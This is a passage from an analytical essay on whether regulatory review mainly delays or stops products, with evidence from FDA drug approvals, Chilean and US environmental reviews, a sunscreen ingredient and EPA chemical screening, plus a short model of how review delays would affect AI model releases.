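Chile's environmental assessments are a good example of review that mainly causes delay. *Delayed and Approved*, by Huneeus, Toro and colleagues, examined 380 energy projects that entered review between 2012 and 2017. The authorities rejected 13 of them, or 3%. Ten projects met organised protests during the review. Their reviews took 780 days on average, compared with 328 for the others, and eight of the ten were still approved. That 80% approval rate is lower than the 97% for uncontested projects, but with only ten cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Protests were also much more common in the more demanding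 of Chile's two review tracks, which takes longer anyway. And the sample includes only projects that the authorities approved or rejected, so it would miss any that companies withdrew because of protests.

### Why officials err towards caution

Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 10% chance of killing 1,000. Approving it now would save 800 lives a year on average. But if the drug turns out to be harmful, its victims can be identified, and their families will ask who approved it. If the official asks for another year of trials, patients the drug could have saved will die of a disease they already had, and hardly anyone will blame the official. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to wait, even when waiting leads to more deaths.

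Asking for more data is also safer for the official than refusing, because a company can challenge a refusal in court, whereas a request for another study doesn't commit the agency to anything.

The asymmetry between wrong clearances and wrong refusals is stronger in some cases than in others. If an industrial chemical slightly raises the rate of a common cancer, nobody can identify its victims either. And people harmed by delay are sometimes visible, as AIDS patients were when they protested against the FDA in the 1980s.

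Some critics think that fees and deadlines now push officials toward approving drugs too quickly. In return for fees from drug companies, FDA has agreed to targets for how fast it decides. If it misses them, companies and legislators notice immediately, but harm from a hasty approval may take years to appear and be hard to trace to the drug. However, the agency can also meet a deadline by rejecting the drug.

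### Peltzman and the 1962 drug amendments

The best-known attempt to measure the harm done by caution is a 1973 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman on the 1962 amendments to American drug law. Under the previous law, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and it could start selling if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. Congress tightened the law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in many countries. Companies now also had to prove that a drug worked and get the FDA's approval before selling it, and the FDA gained control over trials on people.

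From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year based on new chemicals, but from 1963 to 1970 they introduced only 16 a year. To estimate how many there would have been without the amendments, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs responded to measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He projected the model forward and attributed the whole gap between the projected and actual numbers to the amendments.

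The missing drugs might have been useless, so Peltzman also checked expert judgements of the drugs that reached the market. These suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. If the amendments had mainly kept out useless drugs, that share should have fallen. According to *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in the libertarian magazine Reason, he put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

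The main criticism is that Peltzman blamed the amendments for everything that his model of demand couldn't explain. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list several other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s, and advances in toxicology made testing more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and drug companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that companies would have investigated fewer risky drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

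Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where companies had access to the same science and had lived through the same scandal, but didn't have to provide formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, while other causes tripled it. More detailed estimates suggest that regulation multiplied the cost by between 1.8 and 2.3. These are probably underestimates, because Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and many British companies also developed drugs for the American market.

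So Peltzman was probably right that the amendments reduced innovation, but he exaggerated by how much. It is less clear that delay was the reason. Grabowski and colleagues report, from crude data, that the FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. An extra 20 months postpones drugs but doesn't directly explain a lasting fall in their number. For the number to stay lower, companies must have abandoned more drugs or started fewer, which is deterrence. Peltzman's evidence on ineffective drugs suggests that review deterred good products along with bad ones.

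Mulligan (2021) adds in *Peltzman Revisited* that many patients turn to treatments outside the FDA's control instead of waiting for approval. These treatments may be unsafe or useless, so delay can expose people to the kind of harm that review is meant to prevent. He also finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits, though few products are worth as much per month as a vaccine in a pandemic.

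### Twenty-one years for a sunscreen ingredient

The harm from delay is easier to see when a product is already on sale abroad. Bemotrizinol protects skin against both types of ultraviolet radiation that damage it, and the European Union has allowed it in sunscreens since 2000, according to Scientific American's *U.S. gets a new sunscreen ingredient after 27 years*. The United States regulates sunscreen as a drug. In April 2005, a company applied to FDA to add bemotrizinol to its list of permitted ingredients.

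The FDA first responded on safety and effectiveness in November 2014, more than nine years later, when it said it needed more data. Officials blamed a lack of resources and a slow rule-making procedure, according to *Sunscreen* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

That same month, Congress set deadlines for FDA to review sunscreen applications. A trade publication, Regulatory Focus, had asked whether the law would speed up approvals or merely bring "more timely rejections". By February 2015, FDA had responded to all eight pending applications, each time asking for more data.

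The FDA once assumed that sunscreen stays on the skin, but later research showed that the body absorbs some ingredients, and people were using more sunscreen than before. The agency therefore asked for a trial to measure how much of each ingredient enters the blood when people apply sunscreen to at least 75% of their bodies. Companies objected that the tests the FDA wanted would cost millions of dollars or take years, and that any competitor could use the ingredient afterwards. By October 2017, none of them had supplied the data.

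In September 2024, a different company, DSM, filed a new request under a faster procedure. FDA approved it in June 2026, less than 21 months later, according to the law firm Venable's *FDA Clears the Way for Bemotrizinol* (2026). This time DSM had a better reason to pay for the evidence, since it gets 18 months before competitors can use the ingredient.

FDA caused much of the delay, but not all. Almost ten of the 21 years passed between FDA's request for more data and DSM's application. FDA now reports that the body absorbs little bemotrizinol, which answers the question the agency had raised, but the nine years before 2014 contributed little to that answer. Nobody knows how many skin cancers the wait caused, if any, because Americans could use other sunscreens.

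### How long reviews take

The White House Council on Environmental Quality oversees US environmental impact statements. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Agencies finished 41% of the 2024 statements within two years, the deadline set by a 2023 law. A few statements take far longer, and 15 of the 1,903 since 2010 took 13 to 14 years. Partly because of these long reviews, Liscow (2025), in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, gives an average of over four years. He adds that lawsuits take a median of 18 months even when the project's opponents lose.

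Most projects never face a review this long. About 99% of federal environmental reviews take one of two shorter forms, and the longer of these took the Department of Transportation an average of 9.6 months. However, E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint* reports that agencies sometimes have studies done before they give formal notice of a review, which hides part of its true duration.

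According to a letter to Congress from the Council on Environmental Quality (2025), agencies reported missing the one-year deadline for those intermediate reviews 153 times between June 2023 and June 2025, but the two-year deadline for full impact statements only twice. The low count for full statements is weak evidence that agencies finish them quickly, because agencies can extend their own deadlines and few statements begun under the new law could have been two years old by June 2025.

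EPA's record on new chemicals is worse. Among reviews completed from 2017 to 2022, the agency typically met its 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). GAO also interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 16 said they had experienced delays. Some said the delays favored chemicals already on the market, which is a problem for safety if the new chemical is less harmful. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and GAO didn't check every claim.

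More recently, *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, listed 453 chemicals under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 were past the deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. A count of pending cases exaggerates the typical wait, because quick cases leave the queue and slow ones accumulate. Still, the count and GAO's figure together leave little doubt that EPA usually misses its deadline.

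The FDA aims to decide a standard application for a new drug about a year after receiving it. The EU's time limits for reviewing a drug add up to 277 days, not counting pauses. Article 36 sets no deadline for weapons reviews, and governments publish too little about them for anyone to calculate a typical duration.

These durations overstate the delay caused by review if the developer wouldn't have been ready anyway, perhaps because it was still arranging finance or redesigning the project. For wind and solar power, other obstacles may matter more than environmental review, according to Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*. Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, concludes that federal permitting slows construction substantially, but that existing studies can't reliably estimate by how much, partly because they can't count projects that developers never proposed.

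### When a delay amounts to a stop

A delay matters more when the product has a shorter useful life. The table shows delay as a share of product lifetime, assuming that a drug sells for 12 years before cheap copies appear, a power line operates for 50 years, and an AI model lasts six months before a better one replaces it.

| Delay | Drug (12 years) | Power line (50 years) | AI model (6 months) |
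|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.7% | 0.2% | 16% |
| 90 days | 2% | 0.5% | 49% |
| 1 year | 8% | 2% | All of it |
| 2.2 years | 18% | 4% | All of it |

A delay that hardly affects a power line can last as long as an AI model's commercial life. Developers have released some models later in Europe than in the United States, and even a few months' delay can take up much of the time in which such a model is worth having.

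The percentages mean slightly different things for each product. A drug's patent keeps running during the review, although American law can restore part of the lost time, and an AI model's competitors keep improving. A power line will last about 50 years whenever someone builds it, so delay postpones its benefits without reducing how long they last. But if investors discount future income by 5% a year, a delay of 2.2 years makes the line worth about 10% less to them today. Another 18 months of litigation would raise the loss to about 17%, which could make a marginal project unprofitable.

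A delay amounts to a stop if expecting it leads a developer not to go ahead. This can happen even when the delay is much shorter than the product's commercial life. Suppose an AI model would earn 100 a month for six months, has a 90% chance of clearance, and costs 300 to develop and submit. Without a delay, the developer can expect to earn 540, so the project is worthwhile. A three-month delay cuts this to 270, less than the cost. The developer would break even with a delay of about 2.7 months, which would still leave the model more than half its commercial life.

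If a three-month delay surprises a developer that has already paid to build a model, releasing the model late is still better than abandoning it. The same delay may therefore only postpone the first model but, once the developer expects it, prevent the next one from being built. The developer might also skip a delayed model and submit its successor instead. If each new model needs its own review, and each review takes longer than the gap between models, every model could be out of date by the time it is cleared.

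### What the extra time buys

The usual reply is that delay is often worthwhile, because developers use the time to improve the design or gather better evidence. Suppose that a product's users lose benefits worth 100 for each month of delay, but a month of testing has a 2% chance of finding a flaw that would have caused 10,000 in damage. On average, the month of testing prevents 200 in damage, twice the benefits lost, while a month spent waiting in a queue loses the same benefits without finding any flaws.

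Total review times don't separate time spent testing from time spent waiting. The Council on Environmental Quality can't separate the two for impact statements, because agencies haven't consistently recorded when work stopped. To find out what the review time achieved, we would need to know who was responsible for each period of waiting, how the design changed between submission and clearance, and whether new evidence affected the decision.

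To test whether longer reviews improve products, researchers could compare similar products that waited different lengths of time for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a staff shortage. If the ones that waited longer were no safer or better designed, the extra time was wasted. Simply comparing products that reviewers cleared quickly with those they cleared slowly could be misleading, because reviewers spend longer on products that look dangerous.

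Bagley thinks that most of the cost of permitting American infrastructure comes from measures agencies and developers take to protect themselves in court. Some of the extra analysis they do may improve a project, but its main purpose is to survive a lawsuit. He therefore expects time limits to achieve little unless Congress also changes the risk of losing in court.

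## Drug approval: what happens when the applicant must prove the case

The FDA has a strong veto over new drugs but almost never issues a formal refusal. Even so, about nine in ten drugs that companies test in people never reach the market, and many applications fail on the first attempt.

### Where drugs drop out

After testing a compound in the laboratory and on animals, a company asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. In Phase I, researchers look for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. In Phase II, up to a few hundred patients take the drug, and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results are good enough, the company applies for approval.

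The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association, tracked how often drugs passed each stage between 2011 and 2020.

| Step | Share that succeed | Left out of 100 that enter Phase I |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to Phase II | 52% | 52 |
| Phase II to Phase III | 29% | 15 |
| Phase III to application | 58% | 9 |
| Application to approval | 91% | 8 |

Of the 92 that fail, only about one fails after the company has applied for approval. The association counted a drug separately for each disease it might treat. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counted each active ingredient once and covered only 18 large companies. Between 2006 and 2022, these companies tested 2,092 ingredients and won 274 approvals, or about 13%. Success rates across the industry have not improved recently, according to IQVIA (2026), a company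 that runs trials and sells data on them.

Most of these drugs fail for scientific reasons. Harrison (2016) counted Phase II and III failures from 2013 to 2015 and found that, of those with a stated reason, about half failed because the drug didn't work well enough and about a quarter because it wasn't safe. Companies drop such drugs themselves, and many would have sold badly once doctors saw the results.

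Without FDA, however, companies might never have produced those results. After the 1962 amendments, FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had cleared since 1938. By 1984, it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) ineffective. This is much higher than Peltzman's figure of under 10%, probably because he looked only at drugs based on new chemicals, while FDA's review also covered combinations of older drugs. Both figures suggest that companies will sell some useless drugs if nobody makes them run a proper trial.

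FDA also influences what counts as a proper trial. In 2025, its drug centre received over 3,000 applications to begin human testing, about 12,300 trial protocols and more than 4,500 requests for meetings, according to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). If a company learns in a meeting that its planned trial won't be convincing, it can redesign the trial or give up.

### What happens to an application

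*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* covers 1,180 new drug applications. FDA declined to file 73 of them (6.2%) because they were incomplete. The study also covers applications to add new uses for existing drugs. Companies publicly disclosed a reason for only 11 of the 103 total refuse-to-file letters.

The most detailed account of what happens next is an older paper, *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014). It followed 302 drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. FDA approved half of them (151) at the end of the first review and sent complete response letters for the other half. Companies resubmitted 87 of the drugs that received letters, and FDA had approved 71 of those by June 2013, a median of 435 days after the first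 letter.

In total, FDA approved 222 of the 302 drugs, or 73.5%. It probably approved a few more later, since the most recent applications had only nine months to succeed. But Sacks and colleagues left out seven applications that companies withdrew before FDA acted. If those are included, 28% of the drugs had not reached the market by the end of the study.

A complete response letter therefore delays a drug at first and often ends up stopping it. Of the 151 drugs that failed the first time, 47% were approved later and 53% were still off the market when the study ended. In 64 cases, the company had not resubmitted its application.

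Such cases rarely end in a formal refusal. For example, PTC Therapeutics spent 12 years trying to win US approval for Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, and FDA never approved or formally refused it. FDA twice declined to file the application and once sent a complete response letter, and PTC withdrew in 2026, according to Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency*. The European Union let PTC sell Translarna from 2014 on the condition that it supply more evidence, then declined to renew the authorisation in 2025.

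Vanda Pharmaceuticals is one of the few companies to have insisted on a formal decision. FDA sent it a complete response letter in 2019 about using its sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag. Vanda asked for a hearing, and FDA did not issue a final refusal until 2024. The following year, a federal appeals court set that refusal aside because FDA had not justified denying the hearing.

European applications can also fail without being refused, because EMA's committee tells a company its objections during the review and the company can withdraw before the European Commission decides. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* reports that FDA approved 583 new drugs between 2013 and 2023 and EMA approved 424. This gap doesn't show that EMA is stricter, because companies may never have applied to EMA for some of the drugs that only FDA approved.

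### Has approval become easier?

A change in what people count explains much of the apparent rise in the rate of first-cycle approval (approval without a resubmission) from 50% to nearly 90% in two decades.

Sacks and colleagues divided first-cycle approvals by all the applications that FDA had reviewed. FDA's annual reports on new drugs divide them by the drugs approved that year, which leaves out drugs that were never approved. In 2025, FDA approved 46 new drugs, 39 of them (85%) in the first cycle. *The Potential Benefit of Expedited Development and Approval Programs in Precision Medicine* gives a similar figure, 81%, for the 250 drugs that FDA approved between 2011 and 2017. A 2026 paper in Drug Discovery Today found 87% for 2013 to 2023. It also seems to have counted only approved drugs, judging by its description in *FDA Novel Drug Approvals 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy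 IntuitionLabs.

If Sacks and colleagues had counted this way, they would have found 151 out of 222, or 68%, instead of 50%. Measured the same way, the rate therefore rose from 68% to more than 80%.

FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* also covers all the applications FDA files in a year, including new versions of old drugs. Of those filed in fiscal 2024, FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first cycle, according to preliminary figures. Priority review is for drugs that treat serious conditions and could be significantly better than existing treatments.

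| Period | What the figure divides by | Approved in first cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012 | 302 new drugs submitted | 50% (priority 68%, standard 40%) | Sacks and colleagues |
| Fiscal 2022 | All applications filed | Priority 81%, standard 52% | FDA |
| Fiscal 2024 | All applications filed | Priority 76%, standard 68% | FDA |
| 2013–2023 | New drugs approved | 87% | IntuitionLabs, quoting Drug Discovery Today |
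| 2024 | 50 new drugs approved | 74% | IntuitionLabs, quoting FDA |
| 2025 | 46 new drugs approved | 85% | FDA |

According to FDA's report for 2025, the agency approved 39 new drugs in the first review cycle that year and sent complete response letters for 18 others. If all 18 were first attempts, the first-cycle approval rate was 39 out of 57, or 68%. Some were probably resubmissions, so the true rate may be higher. First-cycle approval has clearly become more common than it was from 2000 to 2012.

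This has at least two possible explanations. Companies may be submitting better applications, because they get more advice from FDA and drop weak drugs sooner. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review of failures in drug development, mentions the argument that strict rules make companies more selective, which raises the approval rate. Or FDA may have lowered its standards. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of studies behind each approval has steadily declined since 2016.

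Evidence from fewer studies can be just as strong. Half of the new drugs in 2025 were for rare diseases, which have too few patients to run many trials, and one large trial can be more convincing than several small ones. But the decline in studies makes it hard to attribute the whole increase to better applications.

### Why FDA says no

Lack of evidence that a drug works was the most common problem in the applications that Sacks and colleagues studied. Of the 151 that failed the first time, 89 had shortcomings in efficacy and 80 had shortcomings in safety, and 41 of these had both. The other 23 failed only because of manufacturing or labelling.

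Efficacy problems were also much harder to fix. FDA never approved 61 of the 89 drugs that had them (69%), compared with 19 of the other 62 (31%). Safety problems were about equally common among the drugs it eventually approved and those it didn't, with one exception. During the study, FDA approved none of the 11 drugs that had more deaths in their trials than the comparison treatment.

Many of the drugs were neither clearly useless nor clearly dangerous. In 24 cases, the FDA couldn't tell what the right dose was. In another 20, the trial's measure didn't show a meaningful benefit to patients, for example because it was taken too early. Twenty drugs did better than a placebo but worse than existing treatments. Better trials might have gotten some of these drugs approved, which is why Sacks and colleagues describe several of the problems as potentially preventable.

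For years, outsiders had to rely on companies to learn why FDA had turned down a drug. FDA researchers compared 61 complete response letters, in which the agency explains such decisions, with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 93 of FDA's 687 reasons, or 14%, as Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response* recounts. In July 2025, FDA began to publish the letters, starting with over 200, mostly for drugs it later approved. In September, it added 89 letters for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future ones promptly.

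Manufacturing problems are common in recent complete response letters. Among 43 new drugs that FDA approved between 2020 and 2024 after at least one such letter, 65% had problems with a factory and 51% with the manufacturing process or quality controls, according to a 2026 study quoted by IntuitionLabs. Citeline's *Facility Deficiencies Drive Rising CRL Rates For CDER Biologics* reports a similar finding for biologics, which are drugs made from living cells. One reason is that several companies often share a contract factory, so a single bad inspection can delay drugs that have no other problems.

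These figures overstate how often FDA stops a drug over its manufacturing, because all 43 drugs were eventually approved. A company can repair a factory, but it can't make an ineffective drug work. The letters mostly delayed these drugs, and the median time from letter to approval was 1.28 years.

The letters also show how much depends on FDA's judgement. According to PharmaCircle, FDA turned down a skin cancer treatment from Replimune in July 2025 because the company had tested it without a comparison group. Replimune received another letter in 2026, and FDA approved the treatment later that year. FDA had also accepted a trial without a comparison group as a basis for approving tabelecleucel, a cell therapy, but decided in January 2026 that the trial was inadequate. When the standard is this hard to predict, companies may drop good drugs or take a chance on bad ones.

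FDA's publication of complete response letters has been unreliable. On 20 April 2026, an unnamed drug company petitioned FDA to warn companies before publishing a letter and give them ten days to object, according to BioSpace. FDA stopped publishing new letters that month but confirmed the pause only in July. Days later it posted 14 more, and Fierce Biotech reported that publication would continue. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, had left in May, and the government planned a new rule to give the policy a firmer legal basis. By 12 November, FDA seemed to have paused publication again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

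### Fees and deadlines

In the late 1980s, the FDA typically took more than two years to approve a new drug. In return for user fees, which began in 1992, it now aims to decide 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard applications within ten. For new active ingredients, these periods begin after the FDA's 60-day check that the application is complete.

In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, too little to deter many companies. If a company has already paid for the trials and approval is worth $1 billion, applying is worthwhile for any drug with more than a 0.5% chance of approval. Yet companies drop most drugs that fail in Phase III without applying. They must expect almost no chance of approval, or think that a hopeless application would harm their standing with FDA. Either would suggest that FDA's veto deters them.

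The fees may also make FDA more dependent on the industry. They cover about two thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs, and FDA negotiates the deadlines with drug companies every five years, although it also consults patients and doctors. The current agreement runs out in September 2027.

FDA has approved more drugs a year since the fees began. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* gives an average of 23 a year from 1980 until the 1992 law, 30 from then until 2012, and 45 from 2012 to 2022. The larger increase came two decades after the fees began, so they can't explain most of it. Advances in cancer treatment probably mattered more, since cancer and immune-system drugs rose from 9% of approvals in the first period to 36% in the last.

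Philipson and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh the benefits of faster access to drugs under the FDA's user-fee system against the harm from unsafe drugs. They estimated the benefits at 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. For an upper limit on the harm, they attributed to the fees all the harm from drugs submitted under the system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, about 56,000 years of life. But they derived the benefits from estimates of drugs' economic value, and the comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

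The strongest evidence against the deadlines concerns drugs that FDA approves just before a deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that such drugs were more likely to later need serious new warnings or be withdrawn. FDA disputed some of the data, but Downing and colleagues (2017), studying drugs from 2001 to 2010, also found that approvals close to the deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety problems.

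This doesn't prove that the deadlines caused the mistakes, since reviewers may take longest over the most doubtful drugs. Downing and colleagues also found fewer later problems among drugs that FDA had reviewed in under 200 days, so speed alone is probably not the cause. This fits Carpenter and Ting's earlier finding that faster approval was associated with fewer mistakes.

Under a pilot scheme in 2025, FDA promised companies with "national priority vouchers" a decision in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. It still rejected the first new drug with a voucher to complete a review, Disc Medicine's bitopertin, because the company hadn't shown that the drug's effect on a biological marker would benefit patients, Citeline reports. FDA has since quietly shelved the scheme, according to Liu.

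### Thalidomide, Vioxx and Aduhelm

FDA's best-known success was officially a withdrawn application. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, which was already popular in West Germany. FDA had 60 days to object. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and declared the application incomplete. Each time the company sent more material, she found it insufficient, which restarted the clock.

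Kelsey had read reports that thalidomide damaged nerves, and she asked whether it was safe in pregnancy, but she didn't know that it caused birth defects. In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severely shortened limbs in newborns, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application the following March. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, including some whose mothers had taken the drug abroad.

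In this case, delay achieved more than anyone could have expected, because the evidence of harm came from people taking the drug in other countries. Kelsey's review could not have uncovered the birth defects if every country had waited. The review also did not cover "investigational" use, for which Richardson-Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors without needing FDA permission. Congress closed this large gap in 1962.

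FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck, in May 1999 after a review that could not easily have detected the drug's main danger. In a trial of about 8,000 patients that Merck reported the next year, people taking Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. FDA spent until April 2002 negotiating a warning on the label. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a comparison with a placebo showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

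By the time Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. At the time, the FDA couldn't order Merck to run a new trial or change the label. Congress gave it those powers in 2007.

Even a careful review will miss some dangers, because trials are small compared with the number of people who later take a drug. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 26% chance of appearing at least once in trials of 3,000 people. If 20 million people then take the drug, the side effect will harm about 2,000 of them.

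Downing and colleagues measured how often safety problems emerge after approval. Of 222 drugs that FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 (32%) later had at least one serious safety event, typically about four years after approval. Companies withdrew only three. Most of the other events led FDA to add its strongest type of warning to the label or issue a safety alert. A third is a large share given how much evidence FDA demands, but a new warning doesn't mean that FDA should have refused the drug, since many drugs with serious side effects still do more good than harm.

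Aduhelm was a different kind of failure, because FDA had the evidence and approved the drug anyway. Biogen developed it for Alzheimer's disease and stopped two Phase III trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. Further analysis found a small benefit at a high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. In November 2020, FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven voted no, and none voted yes.

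FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in June 2021 through "accelerated approval", which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it affects a marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aduhelm cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, but scientists disagreed about whether this would help patients. Three FDA advisers resigned over the approval. Congressional investigators later found that FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen, the drug's maker, in a process "rife with irregularities".

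Other institutions then opposed or restricted the drug FDA had approved. EMA's committee recommended against approval in December 2021, and Biogen withdrew its European application before the European Commission ruled on it. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, would pay for the drug only in clinical trials. Few patients took it, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

### Which view fits drug approval

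More than a quarter of the new drugs that companies submitted to FDA between 2000 and 2012 had not reached the market by the end of the study, and those that FDA held back for good mostly lacked convincing evidence that they worked. This fits poorly with the claim that review mainly legitimises what would ship anyway, because a reviewer that merely reassured the public would have approved most of these drugs. Aduhelm is the clearest exception, but even its approval did little to persuade an insurer that assessed the evidence itself.

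Delay explains more. About a quarter of the drugs in the same study reached the market only after a resubmission, and the many factory problems in recent letters suggest that resubmissions are still common. Thalidomide shows that waiting can prevent a disaster, but waiting a year for a factory inspection usually brings little benefit.

The drug record best fits the view that review stops products before anyone has to refuse them. Companies give up on drugs partly because they fear refusal, but also because FDA makes them run demanding trials, which most drugs fail. Many companies would give up after a failed trial even without a regulator, because the results convince them too. It is impossible to say how many others would have sold their drugs anyway, or how many good drugs companies never tested because of the cost. The ineffective products that FDA found on sale after 1962 suggest that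 it keeps many bad drugs off the market.

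## Chemical screening: what changed when approval stopped being automatic

In June 2016, Congress reversed the default for new chemicals, so a company can no longer start production just because EPA has not objected. EPA has published counts from before and after the change, which makes the reform a useful test of how much the default matters.

### When silence meant yes

EPA says that under the old law it "dropped" about 80% of new chemicals from review and let them go to market. Its *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists the actions it took on others. From 1979 onwards, companies filed 40,151 premanufacture notices, the standard application for a new chemical, and withdrew 2,082 (5.2%) "in face of action" by EPA. The agency issued consent orders, which limit how the company may make or use the chemical, for 1,729 (4.3%). For another 1,557 (3.9%), it issued a "significant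 new use rule", which requires any company to notify EPA before using the chemical in ways the rule lists.

By September 2004, some companies had also agreed, in about 300 cases, to suspend the review and run tests that EPA asked for, according to EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments*.

EPA could therefore stop products even when a chemical could proceed unless the agency objected. Because EPA had to raise its concerns to do so, the withdrawals and holds probably include most of the submitted chemicals it kept off the market. Withdrawals and holds together make up roughly 6% of notices.

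EPA had not found the dropped chemicals safe. It didn't have to publish its reasons, and *What the "New TSCA" Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026) calls the outcomes "a veritable mystery to outsiders". Not every dropped chemical reached customers, either. Companies must tell EPA when they begin production, and they sent only 14,206 of these notices, about 35% of the number of applications. Since EPA had objected to so few chemicals, most of those that never went into production probably failed for commercial reasons.

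### When EPA has to answer

By 1 August 2025, EPA had completed 2,321 notices under the new law. A few concern new uses of older chemicals, or microorganisms.

| Outcome | Notices | Share | What it can count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 787 | 34% | Clearance, sometimes with a rule limiting other uses |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,036 | 45% | Conditional clearance |
| Withdrawn | 475 | 20% | Withdrawal, for any reason |
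| Not allowed | 23 | 1% | Refusal, or a hold until the company supplies tests |

EPA thus refused at most 1% of notices, while 21% ended without permission. The share that EPA stopped lies between these figures, because a company may withdraw a notice for another reason, such as losing a customer, and can file again later.

Before 2016, EPA counted only withdrawals "in face of action", but the newer figure includes all withdrawals. The long-run average of 5.2% is also a poor baseline, because withdrawals had become more common by the end of the old system. In the year to September 2015, companies filed 589 notices and withdrew 53 in face of action, a ratio of about 9%. Withdrawals have probably increased since the reform, but by less than the jump from 5% to 20% suggests.

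EPA used to impose consent orders or new-use rules on about 8% of notices, and it now restricts 45%. A typical order might require gloves and respirators, forbid releases into rivers, or cap production until the company has done a toxicity test. Some of these conditions are expensive, while others only require what the company already planned to do.

EPA's study of its own delays suggests that the second kind is common. Companies often send more information after a review has begun, and EPA then has to redo its assessment. The study, *TSCA New Chemical Engineering Initiative to Increase Transparency and Reduce Rework*, examined 94 cases from 2019 to 2022 and found that staff redid some assessments as many as five times. The late information that most often led to a new assessment included details of the ventilation and other equipment companies planned to use to protect workers. A condition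 that requires such equipment makes the company's plan enforceable but doesn't change it much.

By February 2026, the number of restricted chemicals had risen to 1,087 and withdrawals to 491, according to EPA figures quoted by Marrapese and colleagues. The number not allowed was still 23. Marrapese and colleagues say EPA "caused" the withdrawals, but EPA's table doesn't give the companies' reasons.

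### Fewer applications

If review deters companies, it should produce a burst of refusals and a lasting drop in applications. New chemicals roughly fit this pattern, although the burst consisted mostly of withdrawals. In fiscal 2017, the first full year of the new law, companies withdrew 128 notices, 26% of those completed. Companies filed an average of 617 premanufacture notices a year from fiscal 2010 to 2015, but only 179 a year from 2019 to 2024.

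The timing complicates this explanation. Companies filed 416 notices in fiscal 2017 and 371 in fiscal 2018. The number fell most sharply in fiscal 2019, to 178. That year began in October 2018, just as EPA raised its standard fee from $2,500 to $16,000. At the old fee, companies could afford to file notices for chemicals they might never make, and the higher fee would discourage this even if the review itself deterred nobody.

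The number of chemicals that went into production also fell, from an average of 382 a year in 2010–2015 to 133 in 2019–2024. That 65% drop is nearly as large as the drop in applications. Giving up these speculative notices wouldn't have reduced production, so the higher fee can't be the whole explanation unless it also deterred companies from making chemicals they would otherwise have made. Production starts had already fallen to 267 in fiscal 2015, before the reform, so part of the decline may have had nothing to do with the law.

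The American Chemistry Council attributes the fall in applications to uncertainty about how long reviews would take, and says companies respond by developing chemicals abroad. That is plausible, since EPA usually misses its 90-day deadline. If so, the delay is stopping products whether or not they are dangerous.

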